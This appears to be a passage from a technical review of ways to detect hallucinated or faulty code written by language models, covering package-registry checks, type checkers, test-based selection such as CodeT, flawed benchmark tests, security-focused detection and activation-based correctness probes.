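| Evidence | Starting distribution | Probability |
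|---|---|---|
| Name not on PyPI | Beta(98, 2) | 0.98 |
| Name not on PyPI, but one character away from a registered name | Beta(99, 1) | 0.99 |
| No usable response from the registry | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| New package with a single release | Beta(4, 6) | 0.40 |
| New package with no named author | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 |
| New package with an empty or one-word summary | Beta(2.5, 7.5) | 0.25 |

A package counts as new for 180 days. If several metadata rules apply, the detector uses the highest probability instead of multiplying them, because all the rules depend on the package's age. An unregistered name has no metadata, so the metadata rules apply only when the registry lookup succeeds. The two kinds of evidence therefore don't reinforce each other for a single name.

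As reviewers check the flags, the detector adds 1 to α for each correct flag and 1 to β for each false one. For example, it flags a new package called `pyzenith` that has no named author, with a 0.30 probability that the flag is correct. If a reviewer decides the package is legitimate, the rule becomes Beta(3, 8) and the probability falls to 0.27. After 20 such decisions it would be 0.10. The rule for missing names starts with a larger α + β, so 20 false flags would lower its probability only from 0.98 to 0.82.

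Hillah and colleagues based the starting registry values on how reliable a 404 should be, and the starting metadata values on engineering judgement. None of the starting values comes from a measured error rate.

The test on 1,734 programs also does little to validate the probabilities. The correct labels came from the registry lookup, so a plain lookup scores perfectly by definition. The registry part of the new detector was correct in 95.6% of its flags (precision) and flagged 88.1% of the hallucinations (recall). This works out to 10 false flags and 29 missed programs, which is odd for a detector that is supposed to use the same lookup as the labels.

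The metadata rules added ten flags, all for `pyzenith` or another package, `chartcraft`. Both packages exist, so these flags count as false positives, and precision fell to 0.915. Hillah and colleagues didn't judge either package to be malicious. The prompts had asked for both libraries by name, so the models hadn't invented them. The test shows that the metadata rules can single out new packages with sparse descriptions, but it provides no evidence that 30% of such packages are dangerous.

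### Functions and arguments in Python

Even when a package exists, a model can use a function or argument that the package doesn't have. In `pd.DataFrame(df, suffixes=('_d', '_z'))`, for example, `DataFrame` exists but has no `suffixes` argument. A type checker may find such errors without running the program, by comparing the code with the functions and data types that the library declares.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* tested the type checkers Pyright and Mypy on Python code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. It also tested a grammar generated from docstrings, the documentation inside a library's code. For comparison, the researchers asked o3-mini, a general-purpose language model, whether each program would run. The table gives the range of precision, then the range of recall, across the six models for errors of any kind.

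| Checker | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 0.50–0.95, 0.55–0.70 | 0.39–0.76, 0.22–0.82 | 0.28–0.70, 0.16–0.41 |
| Mypy | 0.16–0.65, 0.23–0.46 | 0.39–0.85, 0.04–0.81 | 0.16–0.55, 0.05–0.10 |
| Docstring grammar | 0.34–0.57, 0.10–0.15 | 0.35–0.61, 0.08–0.15 | 0.19–0.45, 0.04–0.22 |
| o3-mini | 0.55–0.95, 0.35–0.73 | 0.61–0.79, 0.06–0.34 | 0.56–0.81, 0.11–0.48 |

Pyright has higher recall than o3-mini for five of the six models on DS-1000, a set of data science problems. On BigCodeBench, o3-mini is more precise for every model, and neither has consistently higher recall. So a specialized tool is not always better than a general one for this task. The type checkers are faster. Mypy takes about one second per program and Pyright 2.5, compared with four for o3-mini.

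On invented library features alone, the static tools flagged between 14% and 85% of cases, but some of these flags were correct only by chance. The researchers inspected a sample of 600 hallucinations to see whether a type checker had flagged the actual problem:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could be caught by a better static tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
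| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

On ODEX, only about one flag in five identified the hallucination. Many of the misses involve details that the declared types leave out. For instance, NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional array, but the declared types don't specify the number of dimensions.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The study counted four kinds of runtime error as signs of an invented feature, but over a third of the sampled cases from ODEX and BigCodeBench came from ambiguous tasks. For example, if a prompt mentions a "dataset", a model may reasonably write code for a table without inventing anything, and the program then fails because the test supplies a different data type.

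### Functions that exist in another version

The study's examples of invented features include `tf.Session()`. This function was a standard part of TensorFlow 1 but is missing from the main interface of TensorFlow 2, so whether it exists depends on the version the user has installed.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) handles this by recording which functions and arguments exist in each version of a library. It labels a name "unknown" if it appears in no recorded version, and "anachronistic" if it appears in another version but not the requested one. The distinction is useful because installing a different version may fix an anachronistic call but not an unknown one. These labels measure model errors, not the precision or recall of a version checker on ordinary programs.

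Version errors were common in earlier models. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of 116 version-specific Python problems when given ten attempts at each.

The most direct check is to inspect the libraries installed where the program will run. Python's `inspect` module can list their functions and arguments, and the type-checker study used it to build its docstring grammar. The registry check should come first, because installing an unknown package can run malicious code.

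A checker also needs access to the user's project, since the project's functions don't appear in public documentation. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) found that mistakes about libraries and projects were more common than mistakes about algorithms, and that most of them came from a benchmark where functions depend on the surrounding code.

### Checking calls against official documentation

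Java declares the types of most variables, which makes it easier to trace what each call refers to. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) uses these types to check code that replaces outdated Android functions with newer ones. The tool builds a table of every class, method and constant in one version of the official Android specification. For a chain such as `f.g().h()`, it finds the type of `f`, checks that this type has a method `g`, looks up the type `g` returns, and checks that it has a method `h`.

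This check catches both invented methods and real methods called on the wrong kind of object. In one example, a model called `setStreamType` on an object that doesn't have that method and used a nonexistent constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`.

Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Codestral-22B, each attempted 51 replacements. The table compares the tool with GPT-5-mini as a judge.

| Detector | Code written by | Precision | Recall |
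|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation check | Qwen2.5 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Documentation check | Codestral | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | Codestral | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The documentation check found 38 of 47 hallucinated cases without a false alarm, but with only 38 flags, its true false-alarm share could still be several percent. The judge apparently received only the signatures of the old and new functions, not the full documentation, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The judge's detections also counted only if its explanation was right. Comparing the code with a reference solution didn't help either. For Qwen2.5, the median similarity score was slightly higher for code with hallucinations (0.844) than for code without them (0.827).

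Most of the tool's misses involved arguments of the wrong type or methods that Android was supposed to call back. It also accepted some invented methods that had the same name as a real method but took different arguments. Tileria and colleagues plan to check full signatures, which should catch many of these.

Even a perfect version of the tool would miss many faulty programs. Of the 68 invalid replacements, 21 contained no invented names but misused real methods or constants.

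## Running the program as a test of correctness

Running a program can expose the misuse of real methods, which the documentation check by Tileria and colleagues missed. The result doesn't depend on how confident the model was. Anyone can repeat a test and get the same result, unless the program depends on something that changes, such as the date or the installed version of Python. A factual check is harder to repeat because two web searches may return different pages.

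### From parsing to tests

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. The table lists mistakes a model could make and the earliest check that would find each one.

| Check | Mistake | Why earlier checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | `return sum(numbers / len(numbers)`, which lacks a bracket | |
| Compiling, in a language with declared types | Passing a word to a function that needs a list | The grammar is correct |
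| Running | `return sum(nums) / len(numbers)`, where `nums` doesn't exist | Python looks up a name only when it reaches it |
| Testing | `return sum(numbers) / 2`, which returns 2.5 for the list [5] | The program runs without an error |

Now suppose the model writes `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`, which has none of these mistakes. The function passes the user's three tests, whose expected outputs are 3 for [2, 4], 5 for [5] and 0 for [−1, 1]. But on an empty list, it divides by zero and crashes instead of returning 0 as the user asked. Only a test with an empty list would reveal this fault. The three tests already have 100% line coverage (the share of lines that the tests run), because the function has only one line and they run it.

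If the user hadn't mentioned empty lists, it would be unclear whether the function should return 0 or raise an error for an empty list. A test can't settle this, because its author has to choose the expected output first.

Parsing finds fewer mistakes in newer models' output. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), which compared models on writing annotations for a program verifier, GPT-4 made syntax errors in 27% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1%. Compilation and runtime errors still occur. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira and Vieira (2026) analysed 86,726 programs with such errors, written by seven models in four compiled languages. They also found that generated code often omits basic input validation or memory-safety checks. These omissions may cause no error until someone supplies an unusual input.

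### Where the expected output comes from

People can work out a test's expected output from the specification or by running a trusted reference solution. A user who asks a model for new code rarely has a reference solution, so some systems have the model write the tests as well.

Models choose test inputs more reliably than they predict the correct outputs. *Nexus* (2025) examined the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for seven benchmarks, and on each benchmark about 80% or more of the errors were in the expected output. For the averaging function, a model might choose the input [1, 2, 6] but give 4 as the expected output instead of 3. A correct program would then fail the test because it returns 3.

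Estimates of how often generated tests contain wrong expected outputs vary widely. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about half of the generated tests failed, and it suggests wrong expected outputs as the main reason. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) attributed only 623 of 14,320 results, or 4%, to wrong expected outputs. But it treated the existing code as correct, so a test that repeated a fault in that code would not have counted as wrong. Having programmers review the tests may not solve the problem, since *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that they judge expected outputs badly.

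### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Generated tests are less useful if they contain the same misunderstanding as the program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each programming task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests. The models then wrote new tests, either from the task description in a fresh conversation or in a conversation that already contained the faulty program. A fault counted as detected if a new test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

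Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Once a model had seen the code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average. Prompting the model to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, didn't eliminate the difference between the two rates. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find.

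Average line coverage was above 95% for every model in both conditions, so the tests generally ran the faulty code. Tests written from the description often exposed fewer differences between the faulty and correct programs, yet they detected more faults, probably because models that had seen the code wrote expected outputs that matched its mistakes. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the expected outputs directly.

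*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also identifies tests that agree with faulty code as a central problem. Most of the evidence comes from single functions, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out, so the size of the effect in large projects is less certain.

### Scoring programs and tests together

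*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to use tests that may be wrong. A model writes many programs and, separately, many tests for the same task. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass.

In the CodeT paper's example, the task is to square a number, and the model writes three programs and five tests. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. The third program passes four tests but is alone in its group, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore picks one of the first two programs, even though the third passes more tests.

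The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and that incorrect programs rarely agree by chance. On HumanEval, it raised the share of problems solved by code-davinci-002, a model from 2022, from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs and choosing from the largest group solved 55.1%, so the tests' expected outputs helped even though some were wrong.

The assumption about incorrect programs often fails. For 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, a weaker model wrote at least one correct program but CodeT ranked a different group first. One task asked for the "sum( first index value, last index value)" of a list, and the programs in the top group added every number instead of only the first and last. CodeT also picks a program even when all of them are wrong, so using it as a hallucination detector would require a threshold on the score.

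*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies the same kind of agreement to the tests, discarding those that don't fit the sampled programs. This could remove tests with wrong expected outputs, but also the one test that exposes a mistake most of the programs share.

### When agreement helps selection

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to measure agreement between two programs. Strict agreement requires them to have the same result on every test. Soft agreement is the share of tests on which their results match, so it credits partial agreement, as the distances of He and colleagues do.

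Menet and colleagues prove that the signal-to-noise ratio (the squared average divided by the variance) is at least m² times as high for an estimate of soft agreement as for one of strict agreement, where m is the number of sampled test suites. Strict agreement is noisier because a single mismatch changes it from 1 to 0.

Each model wrote ten programs and ten test suites, and soft measures generally picked a correct program more often. On quantum programming tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved 42.0% with a random choice, 51.3% with CodeT's strict agreement and 54.1% with a soft version. But choosing the program with the highest average pass rate also reached 54.1%, so considering agreement among programs didn't improve the result in this case. On the hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, soft CodeT solved 38.2%, only slightly more than the 37.2% solved with a random choice.

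These gains are in choosing one program from several. A detector has to rank programs by risk, and strict estimates had a slightly higher rank correlation with correctness. Soft agreement may therefore be less useful for detection than the selection results suggest.

Tests the model writes also can't supply requirements missing from the task description. Menet and colleagues had Qwen3-235B revise its code over ten rounds, using feedback either from its own tests or from the benchmark's tests. Final accuracy differed by 30.7 points on the BigCodeBench tasks and 16.1 on the quantum tasks, but by about zero on LeetCode puzzles, whose descriptions typically include example inputs and outputs. In a separate experiment with MiniMax-M2.7, the difference was 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix reported problems in real software projects.

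A clear description isn't enough. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 improved greatly with the benchmark's tests but hardly at all with their own, which were of lower quality. The gaps may also overstate how much of the user's intent was missing, because some benchmark tests have arbitrary requirements that a model can meet only after seeing the feedback.

### Faulty programs that pass

Tests written by people also miss faults. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold in 2023, the pass rate fell by 15%. Ma and colleagues also took programs that had passed the hidden tests of LiveCodeBench, a newer benchmark, and submitted them to LeetCode's judge. The judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems.

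To study generated tests, Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 contest problems with an average of 37 wrong submissions each. Three open models wrote 50 tests per problem. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions, and they caught every wrong submission for only about one problem in ten. The models' own solutions passed these tests more easily than they passed the official contest tests.

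Adding tests has diminishing returns because similar tests tend to miss the same faults. If the average correlation between tests is ρ, then n tests are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred tests count as about nine, and no number of tests counts as more than ten. If each test has a 20% chance of exposing a fault, the chance of detecting it levels off at about 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, whereas with independent tests it would approach 100%.

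In larger projects, the tests may not run the code that a change has broken. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that developers changed in the original fix, so a patch can break something else and still pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests for code affected by the patch. Because a test can run the relevant code and still accept incorrect behaviour, *SWE-ABS* also generates plausible but incorrect patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests to reject them.

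### Correct programs that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite error. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing those that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

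- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra functionality. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

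The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the 362 problems outside the audit may include more.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Automated agents with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers identified 249. Some tasks had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions, and others had tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

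When a detector evaluation uses test results as labels, an overly strict test can label a correct program as a hallucination, and a weak test can label a faulty program as correct. A detector that runs the same tests would still score perfectly, because its verdicts would always match the labels. A fair evaluation needs separate, more thorough tests or careful human review.

### Programs that work but are insecure

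Suppose a program stores users' passwords by hashing each one with SHA-256 but without a salt, a random value that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. The program returns the expected hashes and passes its functional tests, but an attacker who steals the hashes can crack them more easily than salted ones. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) call this a security hallucination, defined as a program that passes every functional test but fails at least one security test.

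Rahman and colleagues had 12 models write roughly 64,000 programs for 899 tasks that had both functional and security tests. Of the 38,774 programs that passed the functional tests, 14,495 (37%) were insecure. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, the rates were 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sampling more programs rarely revealed the problem, because for 86% of the insecure programs, every other working sample from the same model and task at the same temperature was also insecure.

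Their detector, SPLASH, has a second model review the finished code, usually Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It works in four steps:

1. Remove the comments, so that a claim such as "prevents attacks" can't influence the review.
2. Prompt the reviewing model to revise the code for security and, separately, for readability and style.
3. Feed it the original code token by token under each prompt, and record the probability it gives each token. The difference between the logarithms of the style and security probabilities is called audit pressure.
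4. Add up the positive differences within each statement. The highest statement total is the program's risk score.

One program calls `eval`, which can execute malicious input as code. The reviewing model gave the program's next token a probability of 51% under the style prompt but less than 1% under the security prompt, so its audit pressure was above ln(0.51/0.01), or 3.9. The method can also detect a missing check, because the probability under the security prompt drops where the reviewing model would insert one.

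The table compares methods on a sample of 148 tasks and six models. The first results column gives how often each method chose a secure program when a model had written both secure and insecure working programs. A random choice is secure 53% of the time. The next column gives the share of insecure programs flagged at a threshold that also flags 12% of secure ones. The last gives the share of insecure programs in which the method ranked the vulnerable statement first.

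| Method | Secure program chosen | Insecure programs flagged | Vulnerable statement ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis tools | 55% | 18% | not scored |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 68% | 21% | 70% |
| Yes-or-no question to Qwen | 75% | 27% | cannot locate |
| SPLASH | 77% | 32% | 54% |

The uncertainty intervals for SPLASH and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap on choosing programs. In the larger evaluation, using SPLASH led to a secure program in 74.3% of cases, compared with 74.2% for the yes-or-no question, so audit pressure barely improves selection. Unlike the question, SPLASH can also locate the flaw, although GPT-5.6 Sol does this better on the sample.

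SPLASH can't select a secure program when every sample is insecure, which is usually the case when code is insecure. As a detector, it misses about two-thirds of the insecure programs in the table. Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare, because the task explains 57% of the variation in whether working code is insecure, while the model that wrote the code explains 6%.

Some security tests, like the flawed tests in OpenAI's audits, enforce requirements missing from the prompt. In one category of weakness, 98% of the tasks test an unstated limit. A program that fails such a test may be unsafe to deploy, but the failure counts as a hallucination only if security was an implicit part of the request.

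### When execution is unavailable, costly or unsafe

Some programs need equipment or services that the tester doesn't have. Menet and colleagues left out eight of 151 quantum programming tasks because those eight required access to a real quantum computer. A code fragment may also depend on parts of a project that nobody has written yet.

Running programs can take a lot of compute even when they are short. With 100 programs and up to 500 tests, CodeT may need 50,000 runs for a single problem. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) reduced CodeT's limit to 100 tests on LiveCodeBench because generating tests for longer problems took too much compute. Another way to save time is to run a few tests first and discard the programs that fail. But in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), 80% and 86% of the incorrect contest programs written by two small Qwen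 models passed a single test, so most would still have to go through the later, more compute-intensive tests.

Generated code can also delete files or send private data elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues ran their programs in a sandbox with no network access, a read-only file system, and limits on memory and time. These restrictions reduce the danger but can make a correct program fail. A program that downloads a file needs a network connection, and a time limit that stops an endless program will also stop a slow one that would have returned the right answer.

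## Predicting whether code is correct without running it

Researchers have a model write many programs, label each one as correct or incorrect by running tests, and train a classifier to predict the label from the model's attention maps or activations. The classifier can then score new programs without running them, which is useful when running them would be unsafe. Only the training programs need tests.

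### From an attention map to a prediction

CodeTD, the detector built by Voronkova and colleagues, rests on the idea that a model is more likely to write a wrong program when its attention drifts away from the prompt. It works in five steps:

1. Feed the prompt and the program to a code model and collect its attention maps. The model has many attention heads, and each head produces its own map, with values from 0 to 1.
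2. Turn each map into a graph in which every token is a point. The distance between two tokens is 1 − a, where a is the attention between them, so strong attention means a short distance.
3. Put all the prompt tokens in one group and leave each program token on its own. Then add links between tokens from the shortest to the longest, and note the distance each time two groups merge.
4. Add up these distances. The sum is called MTD₀, short for manifold topology divergence, and CodeTD divides it by the number of program tokens.
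5. Calculate this number and five others for every head, and train a classifier on all of them. Two of the others are the average attention that prompt tokens and program tokens pay to themselves. The rest reverse the roles of prompt and program or measure loops in the graph. The classifier, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.

Suppose a program has only two tokens. In one head, the first token's strongest link is to the prompt, with attention 0.6, and the second token's strongest link is to the first, with attention 0.5. Distance is one minus attention, so the tokens join the prompt's group at distances 0.4 and 0.5, and MTD₀ is 0.9, or 0.45 per token. In another head, the second token is linked to the first with attention 0.7, but the strongest link from either token to the prompt is 0.1. The two tokens join each other at distance 0.3 and join the prompt's group at 0.9, so MTD₀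 is 1.2, or 0.6 per token.

A high MTD₀ should therefore mean that the program is poorly connected to the prompt. Voronkova and colleagues describe higher values as greater dissimilarity, but later in the same section they write that a low score shows a program detached from its requirements. The later remark is probably a slip, because their appendix links large values of MTD₀ to incorrect code, which is consistent with the definition.

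The paper's explanation of the loops is harder to fix. A loop forms when program tokens connect two prompt tokens by a detour. According to one appendix, these loops close quickly in correct programs, but in another appendix's examples, correct programs have more loops than incorrect ones, and their loops last longer. The classifier learns from the labels which direction to use for each head, so its accuracy neither depends on the explanation nor confirms it.

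To test whether less attention to the prompt causes logical errors, Voronkova and colleagues also masked half of the prompt's tokens. The share of correct programs from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fell from 34.8% to 19.5%, while the share with valid syntax fell only from 95.9% to 90.9%. They take this as evidence that it does. But masking also removes information about the task, which could itself explain the additional logical errors.

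### CodeTD and other detectors

The table gives AUROCs, multiplied by 100, for programs written by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. LapEigvals and AttnEigvals also learn from attention maps, but they summarize each map by its eigenvalues, which describe the overall structure of a matrix. Pylint is a static analysis tool for Python. The classifiers were tested only on problems they had not trained on.

| Detector | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
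|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTD | 86.4 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
| LapEigvals | 81.7 | 77.6 | 64.6 |
| AttnEigvals | 75.1 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| Pylint | 54.7 | 52.8 | 61.2 |

Pylint does little better than guessing on HumanEval and MBPP because it has no access to the task, and most of the faulty programs are valid Python that does the wrong thing. CodeTD scored highest on both benchmarks for all five models of about seven billion parameters. On BigCodeBench, it scored highest for only two of the five models and tied for highest on one other.

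Much of CodeTD's accuracy comes from its simplest features. Using only tokens' average attention to themselves, the classifier scored 84.2 on HumanEval and 81.0 on MBPP for DeepSeek-Coder. Adding the topological features raised these scores by 2.2 and 0.2 points, but slightly lowered the HumanEval score for StarCoder2-7B.

The attention maps can come from a different model than the one that wrote the program. For programs by StarCoder2-7B, the AUROC rose from 82.5 with its own maps to 91.7 with maps from Magicoder, a model of similar size. Obeso and colleagues also found that their probes for invented names can run on a model other than the one that wrote the text.

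CodeTD raised the average time to produce a HumanEval solution with CodeLlama-7B from 6.2 to 11.5 seconds, though 5% of the features would give nearly the same accuracy. A user with access to a much larger model may get better predictions by asking that model whether the code is correct. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 89.9 on the MBPP programs using step-by-step reasoning, compared with 81.2 for CodeTD. Combining the two gave 93.2.

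### From HumanEval to MBPP and back

HumanEval and MBPP are similar, so a detector trained on one should transfer easily to the other. The next table compares CodeTD after such a transfer with the average log-probability of the program's tokens, which needs no training and ranks programs exactly as perplexity does.

| Model | HumanEval to MBPP: CodeTD | Log-probability | MBPP to HumanEval: CodeTD | Log-probability |
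|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 67.7 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 71.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 69.5 | 57.7 | 80.3 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 69.9 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 64.7 |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 73.5 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 69.8 |

When CodeTD was trained on a different benchmark from the one it was tested on, its score for DeepSeek-Coder was 11 points lower on MBPP and 14 lower on HumanEval than when it was trained on the same benchmark. It still beat log-probability in eight of the ten cases, but for Magicoder on HumanEval it fell 13 points behind. Voronkova and colleagues suspect that the prompts are part of the cause, since their MBPP prompts include a worked example and their HumanEval prompts don't. A detector sensitive to prompt format would be awkward to use, because users write prompts in many formats.

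The topological features seem more useful for transfer than on a single benchmark. Adding them raised DeepSeek-Coder's transfer scores from 65.5 to 69.9 and from 63.5 to 72.4. But for StarCoder2, one score hardly changed and the other fell. CodeTD also did well on Java, Go, Rust and Lua, but Voronkova and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language, so these results don't show whether one classifier works across languages.

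### The program and the model's verdict on it

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested changes of both benchmark and language using two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem and then judged each of its own programs by answering "Yes" (correct) or "No" without reasoning.

A detector can then predict either program correctness, which is whether the program passes its tests, or verdict correctness, which is whether the model's "Yes" or "No" is right. If the model answers "No" to a faulty sorting function, the program is wrong but the verdict is right. A user who wants to filter programs needs to predict program correctness. Predicting verdict correctness helps someone who already relies on the model as a reviewer decide when to run a more thorough check.

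Campos and colleagues compared six predictors:

- Confidence is the probability of "Yes" when predicting program correctness, and the probability of the chosen answer when predicting verdict correctness.
- The probe is a logistic regression on the activations from one layer, taken just before the model answers.
- LAT (linear artificial tomography) takes the differences in activations between passing and failing programs for the same problem, finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and scores a new program by its position along that direction.
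- EigenScore, the sampling detector that Li and colleagues also tested, gives one score to the whole problem.
- Counterfactual simulation and the value probe use causal localization, explained below.

The verdicts themselves were poor. The average of a model's accuracy on passing programs and its accuracy on failing programs ranged from 57% to 74%, where guessing gives 50%. On one test set of Python contest problems, gpt-oss-20b judged 38% of its own programs correct, although 77% of all its programs passed.

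### Moving to another programming language

To test whether predictors transfer between programming languages, Campos and colleagues used the same contest problems in Python, C++ and Java. They trained each predictor on one language and tested it on the other two, always using different problems for training and testing. Each cell below gives the average AUROC on the training language, then on the other languages.

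| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, program | Qwen3-Coder, verdict | gpt-oss, program | gpt-oss, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759, 0.755 | 0.644, 0.643 | 0.696, 0.691 | 0.542, 0.536 |
| Probe | 0.878, 0.790 | 0.761, 0.668 | 0.859, 0.693 | 0.774, 0.668 |
| LAT | 0.807, 0.799 | not tested | 0.760, 0.666 | not tested |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848, 0.806 | 0.759, 0.728 | 0.820, 0.710 | 0.808, 0.691 |
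| Value probe | 0.861, 0.810 | 0.758, 0.728 | 0.846, 0.666 | 0.713, 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder's programs, the probe's lead over confidence shrank from 0.119 to 0.035 and was no longer statistically significant. On gpt-oss's programs, it shrank from 0.163 to almost nothing. Confidence performed about as well as before because it has no learned weights that could fit one language and fail on another.

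Confidence is much less useful for predicting whether a verdict is right. For gpt-oss, it performed close to guessing in every language, and the ordinary probe performed much better than confidence even after the change of language.

Instead of training a predictor, one could let gpt-oss reason before it gives its verdict. On 498 programs, reasoning raised the AUROC of its confidence for program correctness from 0.68 to 0.73. The trained predictors scored higher than this on the language they were trained on, but slightly lower on new languages, although the samples differ. Reasoning used a median of about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

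### Moving to another benchmark

Campos and colleagues also trained predictors on LiveCodeBench's contest problems and tested them on BigCodeBench's practical tasks, and vice versa.

They conclude that predictors of program correctness transfer between the two benchmarks, and the scores do stay well above 0.5. But the trained predictors did almost no better than confidence on the benchmark they weren't trained on. For Qwen3-Coder, the best of them scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.650 for confidence, and 0.815 on LiveCodeBench, the same as confidence. The gpt-oss results are similar. BigCodeBench is also hard for predictors trained on it, none of which scored above 0.69.

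Predictors of verdict correctness did worse. All three that Campos and colleagues trained on Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench verdicts scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on BigCodeBench, slightly below guessing. This is probably partly because the judge's own mistakes changed between the benchmarks. Qwen3-Coder's "Yes" was right about 76% of the time on LiveCodeBench but only 46% on BigCodeBench, as calculated from the published acceptance and pass rates for one of the test sets. Its "No" was right about 74% of the time on both. A predictor that learned on LiveCodeBench to trust a clear "Yes" would therefore go wrong on BigCodeBench.

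### Causal localization

A probe can use any pattern that accompanies correctness in its training data. If correct Python programs happen to share a certain style, the probe may learn the style, which is no help in C++. Causal localization instead looks for the part of the activations that determines the model's answer. Huang and colleagues proposed it in 2025 for questions in ordinary language and reported that it held up well under shift. Campos and colleagues adapted it to code:

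1. Take two programs that the model judged correctly, for example one that it rejected (the base) and one that it accepted (the source).
2. Run the model on both and pause at the same layer. Suppose the activations are (−2, 5) for the base and (3, 1) for the source. (Real activations contain thousands of numbers.)
3. Copy part of the source's activations into the base's run. Copying only the first number gives (3, 5).
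4. Let the base's run continue. If the answer changes from "No" to "Yes", the copied part controls the verdict.
5. Repeat this with many pairs to learn which part to copy. The information may be spread over many numbers, so the method learns six directions in the space of activations instead of picking out six numbers.

The altered activations are h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b), where h_b and h_s are the activations of the base and the source, and the columns of the matrix R are the six directions. The training pairs also include programs with the same verdict, for which the copying must not change the answer.

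Both causal predictors use these six directions. Counterfactual simulation copies the relevant part of a new program's activations into the runs of 16 fixed programs. If those runs consistently take on the new program's verdict, the method treats that verdict as reliable. The value probe is a logistic regression on the six coordinates, so it needs no extra runs. For verdicts, it estimates the probability p that the coordinates represent "Yes" and uses |p − ½| as its score, assuming that a clearly encoded verdict is more likely to be right.

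For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the method worked as intended. When the language changed, both causal predictors fell only from 0.76 to 0.73, while the ordinary probe fell to 0.67. The value probe beat the best non-causal predictor by 0.042 on average (margin of error 0.021). Probes on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so using just six dimensions doesn't explain the result. Copying activations at prediction time didn't help, since the value probe did just as well without it.

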